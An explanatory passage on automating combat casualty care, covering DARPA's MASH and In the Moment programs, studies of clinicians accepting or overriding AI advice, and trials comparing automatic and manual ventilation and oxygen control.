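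DARPA hopes the MASH system will be about as simple to use as an external defibrillator, according to IMPO's *Sensor-Guided Robots Could Boost Lifesaving Combat Casualty Care*. People already trust defibrillators to determine whether a heart needs a shock. But a defibrillator makes only that one decision, based on a heart rhythm it measures directly, while a MASH robot would have to find a torn vessel among blood and displaced organs.

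The program has about $32.4 million for 36 months of work, all on laboratory demonstrators and large animals. DARPA will judge the teams on how fast they stop the bleeding and how much blood the animal loses, and will study survival separately. An animal could still die after a successful procedure, for example from an infection caused by a torn bowel, which MASH doesn't treat.

### Matching a machine to a medic's priorities

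DARPA's In the Moment program deals with triage choices that, according to its manager, Matt Turek, have no correct answer and divide trusted experts (DARPA, 2023). The program's premise is that medics will delegate such choices to a machine more readily if its priorities resemble their own. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) defines trust as willingness to delegate a difficult decision, and contrasts this with the usual focus on technical measures such as error rates.

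Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, first measure a medic's priorities, which they call decision-making attributes. To do this, they gave people a series of triage problems, each designed to bring out one attribute, such as the importance a person places on saving the most lives. Someone who scores high on that attribute might treat several moderately injured soldiers before one who is close to death.

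People aren't perfectly consistent, so the researchers turn each person's answers into a probability distribution. They then compare it with the machine's distribution using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ p·log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q·log₂(q/m)

In this formula, p and q are the medic's and the machine's probabilities for each kind of choice, and m is their average. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the medic favors saving the most lives in 80 percent of problems and the machine does so in 20 percent, the divergence is about 0.28. The researchers estimated that an accurate profile would take 30 to 50 problems per scenario, but they used far fewer and filled in the gaps with statistical smoothing.

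Next, engineers adjust the machine. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) did this by changing a language model's instructions. One prompt described a person high in an attribute such as fairness, and another described a person low in it. They ran each prompt five times, giving an option one point each time the model chose it under the prompt they wanted to match and subtracting one each time the model chose it under the opposite prompt. Suppose they wanted to match the "high" prompt. If the model chose casualty A four times and C once under that prompt, and did the reverse under the "low" prompt, A would score 3 and C would score −3, so the program would treat A first.

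On 62 written scenarios, this raised the best model's match with a "high" target from 49 to 83 percent and with a "low" target from 51 to 86 percent. The models were small and are now out of date, and the researchers had written each answer so that people could easily see which attribute it expressed. Other teams used different methods. In *Aligning to Human Decision-Makers in Military Medical Triage*, for example, Molineaux, Weber and colleagues used case-based reasoning, which adapts decisions from similar past cases.

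Finally, participants review decisions by unnamed decision-makers, rate how much they trust each one and say whether they would delegate to them. Participants are not told whether a person or a machine made the decisions. This keeps opinions about AI from affecting the ratings, but it makes the test less realistic, because a medic in the field would know that a program was making the triage decisions.

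### Results from American and British medics

In a trial with 32 military and civilian clinicians, Cohn and colleagues found no significant relationship between alignment and trust. They revised the scenarios and ran another study. This time, alignment predicted trust and delegation for the attribute about saving the most lives, but not for one about patients' later quality of life. When they rescored the same answers by a new method, the relationship appeared for both. They developed that method after the first scoring disappointed them, so it needs testing on new participants.

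The largest effects are in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues for a 2026 military health conference. McVay works for CACI, the contractor that evaluates the program. Her group recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and analyzed results from 64. The group measured how much participants favored patients who weren't to blame for the situation, patients from their own unit, their own safety, and searching for more casualties over staying with the current one.

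Participants trusted a decision-maker more when its choices matched their own, but the correlations were only 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for combinations. Correlations of that size account for about 5 percent of the variation in trust. More strikingly, participants chose the aligned program over an unadjusted baseline in 85 percent of decisions, and each unit of alignment multiplied the odds of that choice by 2.75. But they had to choose one of the two programs and couldn't opt to keep the decision themselves, so the 85 percent doesn't show how many medics would delegate to a machine at all.

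Kitware, which built some of the aligned programs, claims more broadly in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that the first phase of the program showed that alignment increases trust and willingness to delegate, but gives no figures. It describes the aim of the second phase as "human-off-the-loop delegation". The journal article *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) offers some support, reporting that such alignment predicts both. None of this work shows that casualties would do better.

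Britain's trial in October 2025 used the American program's methods at bases in Colchester and Brize Norton. Researchers measured participants' priorities on a desktop computer and then in virtual reality. They also showed participants decisions attributed to a lead medic but made by an AI program that either matched or contradicted their priorities. Participants decided whether they trusted this medic enough to delegate, and learned only afterward that it was AI. Dstl announced the trial in March 2026 without giving any findings, and none appear to be public as of early October.

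### Why willingness to delegate isn't enough

Matching a program to a medic's preferences can make the medic comfortable with it even when those preferences are wrong. If a medic tends to stay with the current patient and seldom searches for others, a matched program will also recommend staying, and the medic will probably trust it. Both the medic's choice and the program's recommendation would be wrong if another soldier were bleeding behind the next wall.

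A program with the same goal as the medic, to save the most lives, can still make bad decisions if it has the facts wrong. For example, it may rank a casualty last because it missed internal bleeding. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a person deciding whether to delegate should consider how accurate the system's beliefs are and what actions it can take, as well as its values. By that standard, a medic could reasonably let a program decide which of three casualties to recheck first but not let it withhold blood from one of them.

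People can also become more or less willing to delegate for reasons unrelated to the quality of the decisions. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), the odds that a person would choose a stronger form of delegation rose about 15-fold with each additional point of trust. In an exploratory analysis, people who saw a graph delegated more than their trust alone would predict.

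A program shouldn't match some human priorities. Under the Geneva Conventions, only medical urgency may determine the order of treatment, so a medic may not treat a soldier from their own side before an enemy who needs care more urgently. *ALIGN* (2025) shows how easily a program can depart from that rule. The unadjusted program chose to treat a badly injured thief first, but after it was aligned to favor moral merit, it chose the less injured person who had tried to stop him.

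Alignment may still be useful for choices that have no right answer. A unit's medical director could set lawful priorities in advance, much as directors do now through standing orders, and the program would apply them while the medic was away. The director would also need evidence that the program identified injuries correctly.

### Starting and ending unattended care

Who gets the machine matters as much as how well it works. Suppose medics have to leave 100 casualties, 20 of whom are bleeding internally, and 10 of those 20 would die untreated. Suppose also that an unattended pump would save 6 of those 10 but kill 5 percent of the people who didn't need it. Connecting all 100 casualties to pumps would save 6 people and kill 4. If medics connected only the casualties they had examined and judged to be bleeding, they might save nearly as many and kill very few.

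Someone who has examined A should therefore start the treatment, under a standing order from a physician. Before leaving, the medic would check that the needle is in the vein and that A has no air trapped in the chest, and would set a target and a limit for each fluid and drug. If a drone delivers the backpack, there may be no medic to do this. A comrade could attach the sensors and a physician could authorize treatment over the radio. Until researchers can show that the pack diagnoses casualties reliably, it should probably only monitor A and call for help if neither is possible.

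The limits on fluid and drugs should apply however long the medic is away. A time limit is harder to justify. If the medic expected to be gone for forty minutes and is still away after ninety, A needs treatment as much as before, so stopping the pump would defeat the purpose of delegation. When the expected time runs out, the device should call anyone within reach and keep treating A within the fluid and drug limits.

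The device should stop increasing treatment if A no longer responds as a bleeding casualty would. For example, if A is on a ventilator and the pressure needed to fill the lungs rises while blood pressure falls, air may be trapped in the chest. More fluid won't fix that, and the device should call someone who can release the air.

When a medic returns, the device should keep treating A until the medic deliberately takes over, because the medic may have come only to move the stretcher and may not be the one who started the pump. Before the medic takes over, the device should show what it was about to do, along with the usual record of treatment and vital signs. Norepinephrine should then keep running at its current dose until the medic changes it, because a sudden stop could make A's blood pressure collapse. If the program changed C's triage category in the meantime, the screen should show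 that no person has reviewed the change.

Taking over from a surgical robot would be harder. If the medic presses stop while the robot is holding a torn artery closed, the robot has to keep its grip, but the tissue that the artery supplies may be losing its blood flow. At a design review in the second phase of MASH, DARPA expects teams to describe how the medic and the system will interact. Teams will need to explain there how a medic who isn't a surgeon can safely stop an operation halfway through.

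## Do people override the right recommendations?

The case for requiring a medic's approval depends on medics rejecting bad advice and accepting good advice. If they often do the opposite, the case for automatic control and delegation is stronger. Researchers have measured how people respond to good and bad advice several times since 2025, mostly with physicians judging simulated cases.

### When review lowers the error rate

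Suppose a program decides only whether casualty C is bleeding internally, and the medic reviews its answer. The program is wrong at a rate e. The medic corrects a share d of its errors and wrongly overrides a share f of its right answers. The final error rate is:

e(1−d) + (1−e)f

The first term counts the program's errors that the medic misses, and the second counts the right answers that the medic overturns. If the program is wrong 10 percent of the time and the medic catches half of its errors, 5 percent remain. If the medic also overturns 5 percent of the right answers, that adds 4.5 points, and the total error rate is 9.5 percent, slightly better than the program alone. If the medic overturns 10 percent of the right answers, the total is 14 percent, and the program would have done better without a reviewer.

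Review therefore helps only when e·d is greater than (1−e)·f. In this example, the medic can overturn at most about 5.6 percent of the right answers before review does more harm than good. This limit falls as programs become more accurate. If a program is wrong 2 percent of the time, a medic who catches half of its errors can overturn at most about 1 percent of the right answers.

The limit also depends on what the program has just recommended. Suppose a medic took a first reading of level III on APPRAISE-HRI to mean "bleeding" and any lower reading to mean "not bleeding." In the validation study, that rule would have been wrong for 656 of the 5,895 patients (11 percent), including 59 percent of those at level III but only 5 percent of the others. A medic who caught half the errors could overturn about 70 percent of the correct level III readings before the number of errors increased, but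 fewer than 3 percent of the correct lower readings.

Counting errors this way treats them as equally harmful, which they aren't. Overturning 70 percent of the correct level III readings would mean dismissing more than 180 bleeding patients. The formula also applies only to choices between two options. With four triage categories, a medic can reject a wrong answer and pick another wrong one, so d should include only corrections that end in the right answer.

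### The trauma-resuscitation experiment

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested advice on whether a patient needs a blood transfusion or brain surgery, two decisions that trauma teams make under time pressure. The 35 participants worked for six American health systems, 20 of them in surgery, ten in emergency medicine and five in critical care. Each watched 12 short simulated cases based on the records of injured children. The researchers chose cases that were borderline for one of the two treatments, because advice was most likely to matter there.

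In each vignette, a recorded voice gave the ambulance crew's report and then the examination findings, which took 91 seconds on average. Participants had another 30 seconds to finish answering, with an on-screen countdown. Three vignettes had no AI support. In three others, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them and marked the abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the display also recommended for or against each treatment once the voice had finished. The researchers simulated the AI to control its errors. Each participant was due to receive nine right recommendations and three wrong ones, and knew that the system could make mistakes but not how often.

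The researchers excluded one participant's decisions because of technical problems, leaving 816 decisions. Without AI, participants were right about 55 percent of the time. With recommendations, they were right 64 percent of the time when they decided before the voice finished and 68 percent when they decided afterward. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with recommendations as without AI (95 percent confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70).

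The display without recommendations didn't significantly improve on having no AI, and adding recommendations didn't significantly improve on the display alone, so the experiment doesn't establish how much of the gain came from the recommendations. Neither kind of support significantly changed how long participants took to decide. Accuracy also didn't differ significantly between decisions with right recommendations and those with wrong ones, which is strange if participants did better because they followed the advice.

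Timing may explain much of this. In 134 of the 408 decisions with recommendations, participants had answered and moved on before the advice appeared. When it did appear, participants answered correctly in 36 of the 71 decisions where it was wrong, and incorrectly in 69 of the 203 where it was right. Always following the advice would have reduced errors. But most participants had chosen their answers before they saw the advice, so these figures don't really measure overrides.

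Decisions in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer are more useful to look at. Participants switched to the right answer in 15 of the 66 decisions where the advice was right and they were wrong, and gave up the right answer in only 2 of the 31 where the advice was wrong and they were right. They usually kept their first answers, even though they had chosen about half of them before hearing any examination findings. Twelve participants said they ignored the recommendations, some because they knew nothing about how the system was trained.

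This suggests that advice about casualty C, whether right or wrong, may have little effect once the medic has settled on a category.

### Deliberately wrong advice

In other experiments, clinicians followed wrong advice more often. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included judging AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

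The physicians with flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for those whose advice had no planted errors. If the flawed advice affected only the three cases that contained it, the gap in those cases was about twice the overall gap. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT. No group worked without AI, so the trial shows that flawed advice led to worse diagnoses than sound advice, but not whether it was worse than no advice.

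People can also distrust advice and accept it anyway. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study in which the participants, mostly nurses, trusted wrong recommendations less on average than right ones but accepted half of the wrong ones. The article contrasts this with an earlier study of 223 dermatologists, who relied much more on their own judgment.

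Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, studied a choice much closer to the one the medic faces with casualty A's pump. They put 38 intensive care physicians in a mock ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. The simulated patients had sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The physicians chose doses of fluid and norepinephrine before and after seeing an AI recommendation. They then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

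The physicians stopped 83 percent of the unsafe doses and 29 percent of the safe ones. If stopping a safe dose counted as an error equal to allowing an unsafe one, this kind of review would reduce errors only when more than about a quarter of the machine's doses were unsafe. But stopping a safe dose isn't necessarily an error, because the physician may choose another dose that is just as safe. The unsafe doses were also extreme, and the physicians had no time pressure.

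Seeing the results of treatment may not teach clinicians to stop following bad advice. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to decide whether to treat each of 60 imaginary patients. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but 70 percent of treated patients and 20 percent of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. The 105 physicians in the analysis learned each patient's outcome immediately after deciding.

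They gave the drug to 89 percent of the patients with the "high" label and 56 percent of those with the "low" label. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group, when the correct score was 50 for both. The label affected which patients they treated, and therefore what evidence they saw. Similarly, if the software wrongly gives C a low category, the medic may check C less often and have fewer chances to discover the mistake.

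### Clinicians with AI and AI alone

Comparing clinicians with and without AI can show whether medics would benefit from the software. Deciding whether medics should be able to override it requires a different comparison, between clinicians who use AI and AI working alone.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a review by Wang and colleagues, which found that clinicians using language models did better on average than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis. The benefit varied in size, and the review found a substantial risk that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. *AI Consilium* also describes three randomized trials, published from 2024 to 2026, in which clinicians using AI didn't reliably do better than the AI alone.

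The most recent of these, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), tested a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnoses with those of 70 American physicians and pointed out disagreements. Physicians scored 75 percent with conventional resources, 82 percent when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis and 85 percent when they saw it first. The AI alone averaged 87 percent, which wasn't significantly different from either group that used it.

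*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to fill in the whole error formula. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on skin disease. After each answer, the physician saw a language model's answer and passages from its sources, and could change their own answer. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, which raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

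The counts imply that the program was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, or 12.5 percent. The physicians finished with the right answer in 31 of those 92, so d was about 34 percent. They finished with the wrong answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where the program was right, so f was about 10 percent. Their final error rate was 17.4 percent, but it would have been 12.5 percent if they had accepted every answer from the program. The program made the physicians much more accurate, but they caused more errors by disagreeing with it than they prevented.

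Part of the reason is that the physicians and the program tended to make mistakes on the same questions. Before seeing the program's answer, physicians were wrong on 48 percent of the questions it got wrong, compared with 27 percent of those it got right. The same could happen on the battlefield, where a fit young soldier may keep a fairly normal blood pressure until late in a bleed, which could mislead both the medic and software that relies on vital signs.

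The passages shown with each answer also affected what physicians did. When physicians started with the right answer and the program gave a wrong one, they kept the right answer in 23 of 25 decisions if no passage seemed to support the program, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, but evidence meant to help people check an answer may make a wrong one more persuasive. A display of the program's confidence might have the same effect.

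### Time pressure and the order of advice

The trauma-resuscitation experiment used the same time limit throughout, so it can't show how time pressure changes decisions. But Mastrianni and colleagues describe three experiments that tested this with non-experts. In one, participants saw the AI's prediction at the start, and those with more time were better at moving away from wrong predictions. In another, participants made their own decision first, and those with more time were more willing to change it after seeing the AI's recommendation. Both results suggest people in a hurry tend to stick with whichever answer came first.

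In the third experiment, people under time pressure answered faster and about as accurately when the advice came before their own decision. This is a reason to show C's suggested category to the medic immediately. But if that category is wrong, a medic in a hurry may be less likely to override it.

Asking the medic to enter a category first also has a drawback. According to Mastrianni and colleagues, experiments have shown that delaying advice or requiring an initial decision can make people less likely to accept the advice, whether it is right or wrong. This raises both d and f in the formula. Asking first is therefore most useful when the program is often wrong, and could increase total errors when it is nearly always right.

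In the trial by Everett and colleagues, seeing the AI's analysis first had no significant effect on overall scores. But physicians who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of a case that a clinician acts on. Among physicians who answered before seeing the analysis, scores on these parts rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12.

When the physician answered first, the program received that answer before giving its own. In a sample of these cases, the program's list was supposed to be independent, but it included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time. When the program went first, the lists overlapped completely only 3 percent of the time, although some of that difference could be due to physicians trying to avoid repetition. If C's software receives the medic's category before calculating its own, their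 agreement may mean very little. A designer could have the software calculate its category first and hide it until the medic answers.

These physicians spent more than ten minutes on each case, so the results don't show which order is better for a medic with thirty seconds.

### Whether experience protects people

More experienced clinicians often resist wrong advice better, but they still sometimes follow it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were always right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the later ones. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

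*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of X-ray reading, found that wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points among all participants and 9.6 points among students, while right feedback raised it by about 13 points in both groups. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier studies, also reports that experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow wrong advice. In contrast, *AISIM* reports that doctors using an AI tool moved toward its suggestions even when its top three were all wrong, with no significant difference by experience.

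Experienced clinicians can also benefit from advice. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases of air in the chest, an injury casualty B might have. An experienced medic who dismissed every suggestion would avoid being misled but would lose this help.

Less experienced people can compensate by asking for a second opinion. In the mock intensive care ward, Festor and colleagues found that junior physicians asked for one 70 percent of the time and senior physicians 28 percent. If these requests are counted along with outright stops, the two groups caught similar shares of the unsafe doses, 94 and 91 percent. A medic can get a second opinion only while the radio works and someone answers.

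### From physicians to medics

There is much less evidence about the people who treat casualties before they reach a hospital. Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *From 911 to Hospital*, interviewed 25 American emergency medical clinicians, who worried that AI would be unreliable, miss the context of an emergency, interrupt their work or reduce their autonomy. The interviews help explain why clinicians might reject an AI's advice, but don't measure whether they would reject it when it was right.

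Hou and colleagues also describe an earlier simulation in which paramedics treated a cardiac patient under high stress. The paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their communication, recall and overall performance got worse. This suggests medics should practice a few specific checks before overriding a pump, such as looking at the needle and the sensor. They may manage those checks under fire even if they can't weigh a complicated explanation.

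Medics may be worse than the physicians who were tested at judging which recommendations to override. Medics have less training, and inexperienced clinicians were more easily misled in several of the experiments. A medic may also be exhausted, in danger and treating two other people. The experiments were also too short to show whether relying on AI for months would weaken a medic's judgment.

But written cases also remove one of the medic's main advantages, noticing what the sensors miss. The physician and the program usually receive the same facts, so the physician can disagree only by interpreting them differently. Medics could therefore be better than these physicians at catching errors that are visible on the casualty's body, and worse at catching those that require medical knowledge. The existing experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

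### Rare errors and gross errors

Defenders of review can reply that average accuracy hides the errors that matter most. Researchers often plant many errors to study them, and in several such experiments the machine was wrong in 25 to 50 percent of cases. Real systems may make mistakes much less often. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomized trial with naturally occurring errors, the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or about 2 percent. Only 12 observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error.

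With errors that rare, review may improve average accuracy only slightly, but it could still be worthwhile if it prevents a few disasters. Suppose A's pump and others like it choose 1,000 doses, ten of which are unsafe. If medics performed like the physicians in the mock ward, they would stop about eight unsafe doses and 287 safe ones, or roughly 35 safe doses for each unsafe one. Review would then be worthwhile only if an unsafe dose did, on average, more than 35 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop.

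That condition could easily hold for norepinephrine if each stop lasted a few seconds while the medic checked the dose and chose another, because ten times the right dose could kill A. But if the medic stopped the pump and then had to spend twenty minutes with C, the unnecessary stops could do more harm than the rare overdoses.

Supporters of automatic control can answer that a device could catch many gross errors by itself. Festor and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 19 of the physicians in their study and found that they looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but didn't look back at the monitor or chart any more often. This suggests that they recognized the danger from the recommended dose and what they already knew about the patient. Software, which isn't subject to fatigue, could apply a similar check, such as blocking a large increase in norepinephrine when blood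 pressure is already high.

Such a check would still miss a needle that has slipped out of A's vein, because the dose itself may be reasonable. A medic could find the fault by touching A's arm. To test whether review helps in such cases, researchers would have to give medics faults that can be found only at the casualty's side, then count how often the medics stopped the pump for a real fault and how often they did so when nothing was wrong.

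## Which default does less harm when the medic is busy?

When the medic doesn't respond, recommend-and-wait keeps casualty A's pump at its old rate, while act-unless-vetoed applies the new one. Which default does less harm depends on how often the new rate is wrong, how much harm a wrong rate does and how long A has to wait for an answer.

### The cost of waiting and the cost of acting

Suppose the controller calculates a new pump rate for A. The figures are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary. The new rate is wrong 5 percent of the time, and a wrong rate that nobody stops does 40 units of harm. A busy medic vetoes 30 percent of wrong rates in time. If the pump requires approval, the medic looks more carefully and catches 60 percent, but each minute of waiting does A 0.5 units of harm.

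If the pump acts, the average harm is 0.05 × 0.7 × 40, or 1.4 units. If it waits T minutes for approval, the average harm is 0.5T + 0.05 × 0.4 × 40, or 0.5T + 0.8. Closer checking prevents 0.6 units of harm, but waiting adds 0.5 units a minute, so acting does less harm once approval takes longer than 1.2 minutes. A medic kneeling beside A could answer in that time, unlike one working on C's airway.

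The model leaves out wrongful overrides, which occur under both defaults. Suppose the medic rejects 10 percent of correct rates when asked for approval but vetoes 5 percent when the pump acts by default, and each mistake does 4 units of harm. The expected harm then rises by 0.38 units for waiting and 0.19 for acting, and the break-even time falls to about 50 seconds. The model also treats each rate change separately. If a sensor always reads too low, the pump will make the same error every minute, so the harm figure has to include all the wrong doses.

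### When the answer flips

Without wrongful overrides, the break-even time is:

T = e × H × (a − v) ÷ c

Here e is the system's error rate, H is the harm from an error that nobody stops, a and v are the shares of errors that the medic catches by approval and by veto, and c is the harm from each minute of delay. In the table, only H and c change, while e, a and v stay the same.

| Decision | Harm of an uncaught error | Cost of delay per minute | Acting is better after |
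|---|---|---|---|
| A's fluid, as above | 40 | 0.5 | 1.2 minutes |
| A's fluid during very fast bleeding | 40 | 5 | 7 seconds |
| A small change to B's oxygen | 4 | 0.5 | 7 seconds |
| A large increase in norepinephrine | 400 | 0.5 | 12 minutes |
| A lower triage category for C, who is stable | 40 | 0.01 | 1 hour |

Much of the difference in harm depends on whether the machine can undo what it did. If B's ventilator raises the oxygen too far, it can lower the level a minute later with little lasting harm. The pump can't remove fluid it has already given, and a surgical robot can't undo an incision. Delay also does less harm when the existing treatment is nearly right.

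The medic's attention matters as much as the machine's accuracy. If the medic approves by reflex and catches only 30 percent of errors, approval catches no more than the veto does, and any delay only adds harm. If the medic is away for forty minutes and can't veto anything, acting does 2 units of harm in the original example and waiting does 20.8. Waiting would still be better if an uncaught error did more than about 667 units of harm, which could be the case for an operation or a drug dose large enough to stop the heart.

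### Seven volunteers and three ways to give fluid

Few real values exist for this model, partly because most trials compare automatic control with ordinary manual care, not with advice that waits for approval. An early exception is *Closed-loop- and decision-assist-guided fluid therapy of human hemorrhage* (2017). The researchers bled seven healthy volunteers on separate visits and replaced the loss in three ways, in random order: a fixed-formula bolus (a large volume given quickly), fluid guided by a person with software assistance, and fluid given by a closed-loop controller.

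All three methods brought blood pressure to its target within 60 minutes. The bolus method used 30 milliliters of fluid per kilogram, compared with an average of 5.6 for assisted decisions and 4.2 for the closed loop. For an 80-kilogram soldier, those doses equal about 2.4 liters, 450 milliliters and 340 milliliters. The large bolus also worked more slowly. At 20 minutes, mean pressure was 57 mmHg with the bolus and 69 with the closed loop, and the bolus had diluted the volunteers' blood.

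The experiment made a good case against the fixed formula but showed little difference between the two defaults. With seven people, the gap between 5.6 and 4.2 could easily be chance. The volunteers were healthy and closely watched, so the study couldn't show whether either method saves lives, or what happens when the person receiving advice is also treating two other casualties. The Army and Pittsburgh fluid controllers that followed have been tested on water circuits and pigs, while the large human trials of automatic control have involved ventilators and oxygen.

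### Automatic ventilation in intensive care

*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports the largest adult trial, ACTiVE. Seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland randomly assigned patients to a ventilator that adjusted itself or one that staff adjusted by following a protocol. Among the 1,201 patients analyzed, those on automatic ventilation had a median of 16.7 days alive and off the ventilator in the first 28, compared with 16.3 for the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Deaths by day 28 were also similar, at 37.2 percent with automatic ventilation and 36.5 percent without it.

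Automatic control seemed to keep patients closer to the intended settings. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, an appraisal from a website that reviews critical care trials, reports that the odds of being in a better ventilation zone were 1.5 times those under conventional care, but only 13 percent of patients had enough data for that comparison. Severe low oxygen was less common with automatic control, at 16 percent compared with 21 percent, though the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. The researchers left workload to later studies.

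A smaller crossover trial in four intensive care units gave patients three hours of each kind of ventilation. It measured mechanical power, which reflects the energy the ventilator puts into the lungs. According to *Discrepancies between estimated and geometrically derived mechanical power in invasively ventilated patients*, automatic control reduced mechanical power in patients making no effort to breathe, but not across the whole group.

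ACTiVE compared automatic ventilation with care from skilled staff who were interested in ventilation and checked at least three times a day whether patients could breathe with less help. A medic with three casualties couldn't give B that standard of care, so these results are less discouraging for automatic control than they look. The Bottom Line suggests that automatic ventilation might show more benefit where staff and expertise are scarcer, but ACTiVE didn't test that.

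A trial in newborn units found a similar result for oxygen alone. Franz, Maiwald and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes*, randomly assigned 1,082 extremely preterm infants in 32 units to routine care with or without automatic oxygen control. Earlier studies had found that automatic control kept oxygen levels on target for longer and reduced staff workload. In the trial, 39 percent of infants with automatic control and 41 percent of those without it died or had one of three serious complications, which wasn't a significant difference. The trial stopped early because too few families joined. Staff reported four serious software incidents, none of which appeared to harm an infant, and the researchers recommend testing these algorithms before routine use.

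### The Air Force's oxygen trial

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), working with the University of Cincinnati, supports the trial closest to B's case (Wetsig, *AFRL supports study of advanced ventilation technology*). The registry entry that Decentrialz reproduces limits the trial to patients aged 18 to 65 in surgical or neurosurgical intensive care who needed at least 40 percent oxygen at enrollment. ZOLL Medical says in the protocol that the results will apply to prehospital care, transport and mass casualties, but those settings differ greatly from an intensive care unit with nurses close by.

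*Automated control of inspired oxygen* appears to report this trial, since the design, method of control and kind of patient match. The trial compared 97 patients on automatic control with 98 whose staff adjusted oxygen by protocol. It met its aim of showing that automatic control was no worse than manual control by more than a preset margin. Even so, patients on automatic control spent a median of 30.1 percent of the time in the narrow target range of 92 to 96 percent saturation, compared with 36.8 percent for those on manual control.

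The safety result favored automatic control, with saturation falling below 88 percent at some point in 22 percent of patients, compared with 38 percent on manual control. For B, avoiding such a fall probably matters more than a few extra minutes in the middle of the range. Patients on automatic control also received less oxygen, which would help a medic with only one cylinder.

Staff made fewer adjustments by hand. AFRL's *Autonomous/Closed Loop Control (ACLC) of Mechanical Ventilation (MV)* (2024) reports that in a 12-hour period of the trial, the system made 306 oxygen adjustments and clinicians made 10. If the system had needed approval each time, somebody would have had to respond about every two and a half minutes. *Feasibility and reliability of an automated controller of inspired oxygen concentration* (Saihi, Richard and colleagues, 2014) tested software that proposed oxygen settings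 for 20 ventilated patients. A dedicated research nurse applied the settings, a job for which a medic has nobody to spare.

### Oxygen for patients who breathe for themselves

A wounded soldier who isn't on a ventilator may still need oxygen through a mask or nasal tube. Douin's *Effect of Autonomous Oxygen Titration on Maintain Normoxemia for Acutely Ill Adults* reports a military-funded trial of the Danish oxygen device in 300 such adults at four American hospitals. About 30 percent had injuries or burns or were recovering from urgent surgery. Over periods of up to 72 hours, patients on automatic control spent 85 percent of the time in the target oxygen saturation range of 90 to 96 percent, compared with 63 percent under usual care. This doesn't show that the controller was better than the one in the Air Force trial, because the target range was wider and the patients were less ill.

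Much of the gain came from avoiding too much oxygen. Patients on automatic control spent 9 percent of the time above the range, compared with 29 percent under usual care. They spent 2.0 percent of the time below 88 percent saturation, compared with 3.6 percent under usual care. Four patients died in the automatic group and five in the usual care group, far too few to show an effect on survival. Hospital stays were similar in length.

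The evidence on workload is weaker than the publicity for the trial implies. The headline summary from CU Anschutz says the system reduces clinicians' workload, but the article itself reports fewer manual adjustments and leaves changes in workload to future research. Fewer adjustments may not save much time, since each may take seconds and a nurse may still visit to check the patient. *AI-Driven and Automated Systems for Continuous Oxygen Saturation Monitoring* describes an earlier trial of a related device in 19 patients with chronic lung disease, in which nurses said the device needed much less manual work. The Colorado researchers plan to test their device before patients reach hospital and during emergency transport, where any time saved would matter more.

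Fewer visits could also make a timely veto less likely. *Oxygen Saturation Targeting in the Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* warns that automatic oxygen control may hide a patient's decline, much as A's pump can, and so delay urgent treatment.

### The button on a defibrillator

Defibrillators already come with both defaults. A semi-automatic model analyzes the heart rhythm and, if a shock is needed, prompts the rescuer to press a button. A fully automatic model warns people to stand clear and delivers the shock itself.

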